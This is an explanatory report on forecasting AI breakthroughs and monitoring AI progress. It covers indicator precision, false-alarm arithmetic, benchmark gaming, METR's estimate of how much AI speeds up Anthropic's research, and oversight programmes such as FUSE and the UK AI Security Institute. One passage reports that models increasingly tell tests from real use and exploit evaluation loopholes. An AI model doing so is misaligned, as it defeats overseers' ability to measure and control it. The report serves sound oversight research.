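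A precision of 10% is better than guessing only if fewer than 10% of clusters grow this fast. ETO puts the share in its newer data at just under 9%, and at that rate random picks would have done almost as well. Rahkovsky and colleagues expected only 3 to 4%, which would make the flags about three times as precise as random picks. CSET has not reported recall for the live forecasts, but it was probably low. If 2,000 flags had a precision of 10% and 9% of the eligible clusters grew fast, the model found about 200 of the 5,000 fast-growing clusters, or 4%.

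ETO has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and reports large gains in predictive power. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the dataset now flags about 5% of clusters. ETO tested the network on clusters held out of training, but these came from the same years as the training clusters, 2015 to 2022. The test therefore doesn't show how well the network predicts for years outside its training data, where the old model's results were disappointing. The forecasts for 2026 to 2028 will provide a proper test of this.

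Fast growth is also different from a breakthrough. The 2021 article's list of leading clusters, based on data from about two years before ChatGPT, included "text completion" and "neural conversation models" in language research. The list also included "hate speech detection", and its second-ranked cluster in general AI was "multiple attribute decision". A reader in 2021 could not have told from the list which clusters would matter.

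### Predicting new links and new results

Entrants in Science4Cast, a 2021 contest, made more specific predictions. They used a network of about 64,000 concepts, which the organisers had built from 143,000 AI papers, to predict which pairs of concepts not yet studied together would appear in the same paper within three years. Given one pair that later did and one that didn't, the best entries scored the pair that did higher more than 90% of the time. Entries that used hand-picked features of the network did better than those that relied entirely on machine learning.

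That accuracy is less useful than it sounds. A network of 64,000 concepts contains about two billion possible pairs, and nearly all of them stay unlinked. An entry that wrongly flagged only 1% of those would produce about 20 million false alarms. Two concepts can also appear together in a paper that contains no important finding.

Language models can sometimes predict a study's results. In BrainBench, a test published in 2024, models read two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one with altered findings, and had to pick the real one. They were right 81% of the time, and human neuroscientists 63%. In another 2024 study, GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. Both results are impressive compared with those of the cancer specialists, though clinical trials are probably harder to predict.

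These tests begin after somebody has chosen the experiment. A model that can predict whether a method will work could help a laboratory decide what to try, but forecasting a breakthrough also requires knowing whether anyone will try the method and when.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

An indicator can fire before most breakthroughs even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening in any given year, and an indicator fires in 80% of the years before one and in 20% of other years. Out of 1,000 years of observation (such as 50 fields for 20 years each), 50 would precede a breakthrough, and the indicator would fire in 40 of them. It would also fire in 190 of the other 950. A breakthrough would therefore follow 40 of the 230 alarms, or 17%.

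| Fires before a breakthrough | Fires in other years | Chance of a breakthrough after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 21% | 0% |
| 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |

Suppose breakthroughs come in 5% of years, and an indicator gives an alarm for 80% of them and in 20% of other years. The chance of a breakthrough after an alarm is then 17%. Catching every breakthrough would raise that chance only to 21%, while cutting false alarms to 5% of other years would raise it to 46%. When breakthroughs are this rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

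Combining several imperfect indicators can help, and Sarma and colleagues recommend it. If two indicators like the first one in the table were independent and both fired, the chance would again be 46%. But AI indicators, like forecasting questions about AI, are rarely independent. If the second indicator always fires with the first, the chance stays at 17%.

An alarm that is right only 17% of the time may still be worth acting on. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather put slightly too much effort into watching false canaries than miss an important one. That is reasonable when the response is to look more closely, but the argument is weaker for responses that do more harm if the alarm is false. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature regulation can favour large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempt as a result.

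The hit rate is the hardest number to measure because breakthroughs are rare. If a field has a 5% chance of a breakthrough each year, observing ten would take about 200 years on average. Researchers can pool data from many fields, as CSET does, but then they have to assume that an indicator that works in biology or materials science also works in AI.

### When an indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The reply to Etzioni raised this problem for Winograd schemas, whose rigid format makes them easier to train for than an open conversation with an expert. Sarma and colleagues describe several later examples. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4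 for conversational style and entered it in a public ranking, but the version it released was substantially different.

Outsiders may not know how far to trust a benchmark score even when no one has cheated. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. OpenAI's access does not prove that it trained on the problems.

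In the false-alarm example, if training for a test makes an indicator fire in 20% of ordinary years instead of 5%, the chance of a breakthrough after an alarm falls from 46% to 17%. A test also stops being useful as an indicator once AI systems score near the maximum. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below expert level. By September it was close to saturation, so anyone relying on it needed a new indicator.

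A forecast can also become more accurate when people use it as a target. Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as a baseline for planning. Benchmarks differ from transistor counts because a model can get a higher score without becoming much more capable, whereas a company can reach the transistor target only by making better chips.

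### Breakthroughs that nobody publishes

Secrecy makes an indicator miss breakthroughs. Suppose the best indicator in the table depends on public information, and laboratories keep half of their preparatory work secret. The indicator would then give an alarm before only 40% of breakthroughs. The chance of a breakthrough after an alarm would fall from 46% to 30%, and the chance after no alarm would rise from 1.1% to 3.2%, so the lack of an alarm would be less reassuring.

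Some work also moves too fast for indicators based on published papers. Rahkovsky and colleagues allow about 150 days between a paper's publication and its appearance in their database. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 11 days after it began training the model involved.

A sudden drop in publications on a topic can be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals, concluded that those countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The disappearance was informative because fission had recently been one of the busiest subjects in physics and there was an obvious military reason to hide the work. A similar drop would be harder to interpret in AI, because the leading companies have been publishing less for years and have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

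AI companies probably hold the most useful evidence, including records of how much of their research is now done by AI. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to a sudden jump in capabilities. They propose that companies share such data with regulators or independent evaluators, but acknowledge that no company has much reason to go first.

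## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Most trend lines assume that researchers will keep improving AI at a steady rate. If AI speeds up its own development, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and a forecast based on the old rate will predict breakthroughs too late. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the research group Forethought, uses the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for any such process, whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it.

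The pace of progress depends heavily on how much each advance speeds up research. Suppose a company makes a year's worth of progress in 12 months, and each year's worth doubles the speed of its research. The next three years' worth take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so the company makes four years of progress in less than two. If each year's worth makes research only 10% faster, the same progress takes about three and a half years.

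This is the main reason Sarma and colleagues single out the speed-up of AI research as an indicator. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Forethought examines two obstacles to this. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought thinks better algorithms could ease both problems by making experiments and training more efficient, and recommends watching for early signs.

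People who look for those signs use four kinds of measure, which are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Recent figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% of the code Anthropic added in May 2026 | Whether the code was useful, and all work other than coding |
| Individual productivity | Anthropic staff reported being about 12 times as productive in October 2026 | Delays elsewhere in the company |
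| Success on real research tasks | OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026 | How much human time the agents saved |
| Pace of capability gains | Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | Why the pace increased |

### How much of the work AI does

The 80% figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The company also reported that its engineers were each adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

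Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless thinks the eightfold rise shows a large gain in research. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He adds that others at METR disagree.

A simple model shows how estimates of the speedup depend on their assumptions. In this model, research output equals *code*^*a* × *other work*^(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. If that share was a third, eight times as much code with no change in other work doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If it was half, output is 2.8 times as high. The model assumes that extra code remains useful even when nobody does more of the other work.

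A reader of Kwa's note considered the opposite case, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Someone who used to spend half their time coding could then at most double their output of both, even if coding took no time. If their lines of code rose eightfold, most of the new code wouldn't be needed for research of the old kind, so the line count would be a poor measure of how much faster research was going.

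Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover more than code. It estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that it directs the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

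The share of work that AI leads is also different from the speed of research. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude helping people with the other 74%. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The formula suggests why the last part matters so much. Automating 90% of the work can make research at most ten times as fast, but automating 99% could make it a hundred times as fast, if computing power and training time allowed.

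### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure than 1.35. In informal polls and interviews, those using its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Heavy users of the older Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, according to a LessWrong post by wunan, who suspected that even those figures were inflated.

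Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers. A few extreme answers can also skew an average. If nine people say 3 and one says 93, the average is 12.

METR's other reason is that an individual's speed-up differs from the company's. Employees may be thinking mainly of the part of their job where AI helps most. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.85. An employee could therefore honestly answer 12 even if the company's research went less than twice as fast.

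People can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers, who did 246 tasks on software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

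This trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which makes it hard to use their answers as a measurement. It doesn't show that the real gain at Anthropic is small. The developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their figure of 12 would become 8. The tools in the trial were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and the developers knew their projects unusually well.

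A follow-up meant to track the effect as AI improved began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, according to METR (2026). But more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* concludes that the data are an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI and probably understate it.

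Suppose AI makes half of all tasks three times as fast and has no effect on the rest. If every task takes an hour without AI, the average falls to 40 minutes. But developers will be most reluctant to risk having to do the first kind of task without AI. If they keep all of those tasks out of the experiment, it will show no gain. METR said the true speed-up could be much higher among the missing developers and tasks, and started redesigning the study. We therefore can't tell from the follow-up whether the slowdown of early 2025 has become a twofold gain or a tenfold one.

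METR (2026) also tried better survey questions, asking technical workers about the value of what they produce as well as their speed. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours is 12 times as fast, but the chart may add little value if they wouldn't otherwise have made it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the 349 respondents reported a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, and there are reasons to doubt even that.

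The weakness of self-reports had already affected one company's official risk assessment. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on internal tests that outsiders could not see.

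METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. The arithmetic seems to support this. If AI did half of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be nearly twice as fast, even with no job fully automated.

### How often AI succeeds at real research tasks

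Records of the tasks AI agents complete are harder to exaggerate than opinions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave agents' monthly success rates on tasks inside the company from January to July, grouped by task length. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it extended the figures and changed the method. By October the agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Google DeepMind published a chart of similar figures when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period.

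The data are less impressive than the announcement. OpenAI's definition of an intern requires a well-defined task but no particular success rate, so an intern that can do some tasks lasting days may still fail at most tasks lasting an afternoon. Help Net Security reported in September that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to criticize forecasts based on benchmarks. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because he raised OpenAI's to allow for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's task-length horizon are much higher, at about six hours for Google's agents (41 times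 his figure) and nine hours for OpenAI's (33 times).

Part of this gap arises because, as Naam acknowledges, a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR measures. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which probably reflects the difference between well-defined tasks that a computer can grade and ordinary research.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests how wide that difference could be. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% task-length horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet it gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Horizons of nine minutes and nine years can both be correct if they refer to different kinds of work. Naam's criticism is strong against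 anyone who applies a horizon from one kind to the other.

A low success rate is weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research. Few people would leave an assistant's work unchecked if the assistant failed at one task in five, but they might still benefit from one who failed half the time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 45% of the time, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the researcher does the task whenever the agent fails, the average time is 0.5 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.15 hours, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. If instructing and checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.15 hours, and using the agent wastes time. The companies' success rates don't show which case is more typical.

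Naam also argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters' curves predict. This is a more direct challenge to claims of acceleration. But researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and they may well choose harder ones as agents improve. If so, the success rate on three-hour tasks could stay level while the agents got considerably better. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same, but they are less like real work.

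### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed study of the pace of capability gains. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's article, they interviewed about 15 key employees and saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and figures on algorithms, computing power and staff numbers.

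The AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate compares the index's slope before and after that date. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company's best model scores 100 in April 2024, 115 in October 2025 and 134 in October 2026. The index rose 15 points in the first 18 months, or 10 a year, and then 19 points in the next year, which is 1.9 times as fast. At the old rate, those 19 points would have taken 1.9 years, which is why METR wrote that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one.

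Either slope can be wrong. If the final score in this example is 3 points too high, the ratio falls to 1.6. If the company's progress was unusually slow before October 2025 and 13 points a year would have been normal, the ratio falls to about 1.5. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, lists the second problem, an unusually low early growth rate, among the reasons METR might have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check.

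METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The news agency AP reports that members of METR's team disagreed.

The estimate had been rising as it covered more models. Anthropic's documentation gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and then 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3.

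The index may also miss progress that matters for research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an internal model, "Model 2", that scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the model made a big jump on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic had not trained it in the wide range of skills that count toward the AECI. METR likewise warned that the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects. The index can therefore understate the progress of a model built to do research, even though it can exaggerate progress on messy work in general.

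### Did AI cause the faster pace?

METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, not 80% of the progress itself. In the invented example, the pace rose from 10 to 19 points a year. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 7.2 points and other changes added 1.8. Without the extra help from AI, the company would still be gaining 11.8 points a year, so AI would have made its progress about 1.6 times as fast. The calculation leaves out any speedup from AI that Anthropic's researchers were already using before October 2025.

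The estimate is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions. It also fits OpenAI's task data if the two companies' agents are about equally good, because agents that often fail at three-hour tasks can still help someone who checks their work.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. As Naam summarises their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and how much AI contributed remains open. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing power, for example, rose about sixfold between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, from about $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion, though some of it paid for serving customers rather than for research. These amounts are calculated from figures in Hindustan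 Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, which reports that revenue rose from $376 million to $11.6 billion over that period while spending on computing power fell from 251% of sales to 48%.

METR replies to the simplest version of this argument that it confidently ruled out faster growth in *training* computation as the cause. Other inputs could still be the cause, such as computation for experiments, the number of researchers and the data they buy. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the disagreement is about 2026, when METR thinks AI became the main cause. Outsiders can't resolve it with published figures, because they would need to know how Anthropic divided its computing power and staff between research and everything else.

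Forecasts depend on whether money or AI is causing the acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026, and he points out that more revenue pays for more computing power. If money caused the acceleration, it should fade when revenue growth slows. Anthropic's revenue growth may already be slowing, since it was about 45% in the third quarter, a third of the rate in the second. If AI caused the acceleration, slower revenue growth would matter less, and each better model could increase the pace again. A year in which spending levelled off would be a good test of the two explanations.

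Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Naam thinks much of its acceleration in the public record came from starting behind the leading companies, and a company that is behind can copy what has worked elsewhere. As a rough comparison, OpenAI's models have recently improved on OpenAI's internal index at close to the rate Epoch AI found for the best models since 2024. The indexes aren't identical, so this can't rule out a smaller acceleration at OpenAI, but it shows no sign of a doubling. METR's finding should not be generalized to the whole industry.

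### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that its conclusions depended on the removed evidence but could not publish it. METR also said that Anthropic had turned down a few of its requests for data. It wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

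Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster. This concern is reasonable for methods but less convincing for quantities such as the share of computing power that goes to research. Publishing those would help readers judge Imas and Garicano's argument without telling a competitor how to build anything. McCandlish promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

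METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration and saw no evidence of important limits on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the result. Anthropic's cuts affect this finding most, because they removed the analysis behind it and left readers with only the conclusion. These limits are the biggest factor in whether a twofold speed-up stays at two or keeps growing.

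According to the American broadcaster KSL, METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders could not have learned this from Anthropic's publications. METR does not take payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and the computing credits to run them.

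Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by using public records. METR's staff have looked at whether discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security are arriving faster. They have also looked at who contributes improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can repeat such work without a company's permission. But public records lag behind what the companies are doing, and an outside contest may not reveal a speed-up that depends on unreleased models and far more computing power than its entrants can afford.

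## How monitoring programmes are organised

METR could measure progress inside Anthropic only because the company gave it access. Most organisations that monitor research must rely on published papers, released models or people's forecasts. Their programmes can be compared by what they collect, what access they have, how often they report and who must act on the results.

| Programme | What it collects | Access | How often it reports | Who must act |
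|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE, an American intelligence project (2011–2017) | Papers and patents | Public documents | Meant to scan continuously | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests of AI models | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Posts through the year; first trends report in December 2025 | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | Research findings, reviewed by experts | Mostly public evidence | Yearly, with shorter updates | Nobody |
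| OECD AI Capability Indicators | Expert ratings of AI against human abilities | Mostly public evidence | First version in 2025 | Nobody |
| Epoch AI | Computing power, costs and benchmark scores | Mostly public evidence | Continuously | Nobody |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Scores of unreleased models | One report, after 11 weeks | Nobody |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | The companies' own tests | Everything the company has | When a company assesses a model or its overall risk | The company |

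Japan's Delphi surveys would fit the same pattern, since they inform ministries about every five years but don't bind them. Only the companies' frameworks create a duty to act, and the company that must act also does the measuring.

### FUSE and the search for emerging fields

IARPA, the American intelligence research agency behind several forecasting tournaments, launched FUSE in September 2011 to speed up the search for emerging technologies around the world, according to ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program* (2011). IARPA hypothesised that new technologies leave detectable traces in scientific papers and patents. FUSE's software was meant to read this literature in English and Chinese, pick out technical terms that seemed to be emerging, and show analysts the evidence for each choice. One team, led by the defence company BAE Systems, included three universities and the firm 1790 Analytics,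 according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (2012). IARPA later drew on FUSE for ForeST, the programme behind SciCast.

The main difficulty was deciding what counted as success. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), one of whom was FUSE's founding manager, give an inside account in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*. Some tests compared the software's rankings with expert opinion, while others compared them with how often people used the terms in later years. Growth rates could mislead when numbers were small, because a term that goes from two papers to six has tripled but may still not matter. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the data teams used to train their systems.

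After talking to potential users, the programme settled on a minimum standard of 33% precision and 50% recall. This means that a third of the terms at the top of the list should become prominent, and that these should include half of all the terms that do. If 100 terms become prominent, for example, a list of 150 would have to contain 50 of them. That makes 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses, so hits are 25% of the 200 terms counted. Klavans and colleagues say this is slightly better than usual for three-day forecasts of extreme weather.

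Researchers who credit FUSE with practical and scientific advances later developed a method that provides the clearest test of its standard, and CSET adapted that method for its forecasts. The method predicted which of about 100,000 clusters of papers would grow unusually fast over three years. It exceeded FUSE's 25% standard in six of nine broad fields, performing well in computing and medicine but badly in the social sciences and sustainability research.

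This result depended on leaving out clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. When small clusters were included, the method missed the 25% standard in every year. Klavans and colleagues also set the length of the list at one and a half times the number of clusters that later grew fast, a number a real forecaster would not know. CSET's live forecasts, with a precision of about 10%, are probably a better guide to how such a system performs in use.

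Leaving out small clusters makes sense for an official who would never act on seven papers, but it is a serious limitation for anyone looking for breakthroughs. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a detector that dates the rise of sofosbuvir, a drug that cures hepatitis C, to July 2011, more than two years before American regulators approved it. The medical database PubMed then held eight records about the drug. Gracia chose this case because it is famous, and concedes that it does not show how often the detector is right.

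### Programmes that check their own lists

Gracia looked for organisations that publish lists of emerging topics and later report how accurate the lists were. He found no company or public programme that does this, and only one academic study that fixed its criteria in advance and then tested them on later years. That study had a precision of 27% and a recall of 63%, which gives 23% on FUSE's measure, just below the standard.

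His verdict on public programmes seems to fit most of the field, but it is too harsh, because Japan has reviewed its old surveys for decades. IARPA is another partial exception. *Anticipatory Intelligence*, a description of its forecasting programmes, lists lead time, accuracy, false positives and false negatives among the measures IARPA uses to score them.

Gracia proposes that organisations seal their lists in advance. They would fix the date, the candidates, the rule for success and the comparison with chance, then publish a digital fingerprint of the list so that nobody could change it unnoticed. The choice of comparison greatly affects how good a detector looks. In a backtest, 85 of his detector's 120 picks became fast-growing topics. Random picks from all the topics in the database would have found about 2, which makes the detector look 47 times better than chance. Random picks from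 the detector's own shortlist would have found 27, so the final ranking was only about three times better than chance.

Even the second figure may overstate the detector's performance, because Gracia's company developed it knowing which topics had grown. The company also hasn't published the detector's design. The sealed forecasts will be a fairer test when they come due in 2029 and 2030.

### The UK AI Security Institute

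The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science department, tests AI models directly. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models, but had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was AISI's first public analysis of two years of testing. It covers areas such as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

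AISI's cyber tests show why the frequency of reporting matters. Like METR, the institute estimates the length of task that AI can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Over a year, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every eight months and 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A government that relied on the November estimate for a year would therefore have expected less than half the growth that the February estimate implies.

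More frequent reports wouldn't solve the problem of running out of hard tasks. The two models almost always completed the longest tasks in the set, even though AISI limited how much text they could process. AISI says that without the limit, success rates would have been too high to calculate a reliable task length.

AISI also tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulations are closer to real attacks than short puzzles are, but AISI warns that its evidence doesn't show how AI would do against well-defended companies, or when AI will reach any particular threshold.

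Another AISI measurement comes closer to estimating lead time. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, the release of a closed model with a dangerous new ability gives governments about half a year before people can use that ability without the company's safeguards. That may be long enough to warn banks and hospitals, but probably not to replace their old systems.

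### Reports and indicators for governments

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews evidence on AI safety for governments. It began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. AISI staff help to run its secretariat. The writers control the content and make no policy recommendations, which probably helps explain how the report can have advisers from both China and the United Kingdom.

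A review this broad takes time, and its figures can become outdated quickly. The February 2026 edition says AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR's estimate for the best model was about three hours at an 80% success rate, so if "reliably" means roughly 80%, the figure was too low by a factor of six after three months. The press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026) instead mentions tasks of "multiple hours". Both descriptions can be right, because AI can complete longer tasks at lower success rates, but a minister who read only one would get a very different impression of what AI can do depending on which it was.

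The organisers also publish shorter updates between editions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) appeared in November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management. These updates shorten the wait for new information, but they are still less current than a tracker that adds results as they appear.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the first version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction and handling objects, using five-level scales on which the top level is roughly human ability. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* put the best systems of late 2024 at level two or three on all nine. These ratings are much easier for an official to understand than a score of 150 on Epoch AI's index, and they show where AI remains weak. But the indicators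 are likely to be slow to warn of a particular breakthrough, because each level covers a wide range of ability and AI could improve a great deal before a rating changed.

Epoch AI's public database is better for watching detailed trends. Sarma and colleagues note that Epoch AI regularly updates its figures on computing power, hardware efficiency, electricity use and training costs. Stanford University's AI Index covers a wider range of subjects, including research, investment, laws and public opinion, but appears only once a year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks a large group of forecasters to estimate probabilities for questions relevant to policy. It can cover events without trend data, though its forecasters mostly work from public information.

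### Who sees unreleased models

Public trackers can usually measure a model only after its release. AISI and METR can sometimes test one earlier if the developer cooperates. Sarma and colleagues say that such testing requires good information security and trust between the tester and the developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, and a plan to combine assessments of individual companies into a public assessment of the whole industry.

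Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing a model before release could miss a dangerous ability. Assessors have another source of evidence if they can also see how a company's staff use the model, as METR could at Anthropic.

The company can decide how much of the evidence to publish, as Anthropic did, whereas AISI can report exactly how many of its ten simulated attacks succeeded.

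In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, with what ETV Bharat describes as "employee-like access". Amodei suggested METR as an evaluator.

The pledges have not yet led to any published findings that show whether the idea works. METR's November report doesn't provide any, because the work began before Amodei's proposal, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said it was separate from the embedded evaluators. His statement came almost eight weeks after the pledge and gave no date for the evaluators to start.

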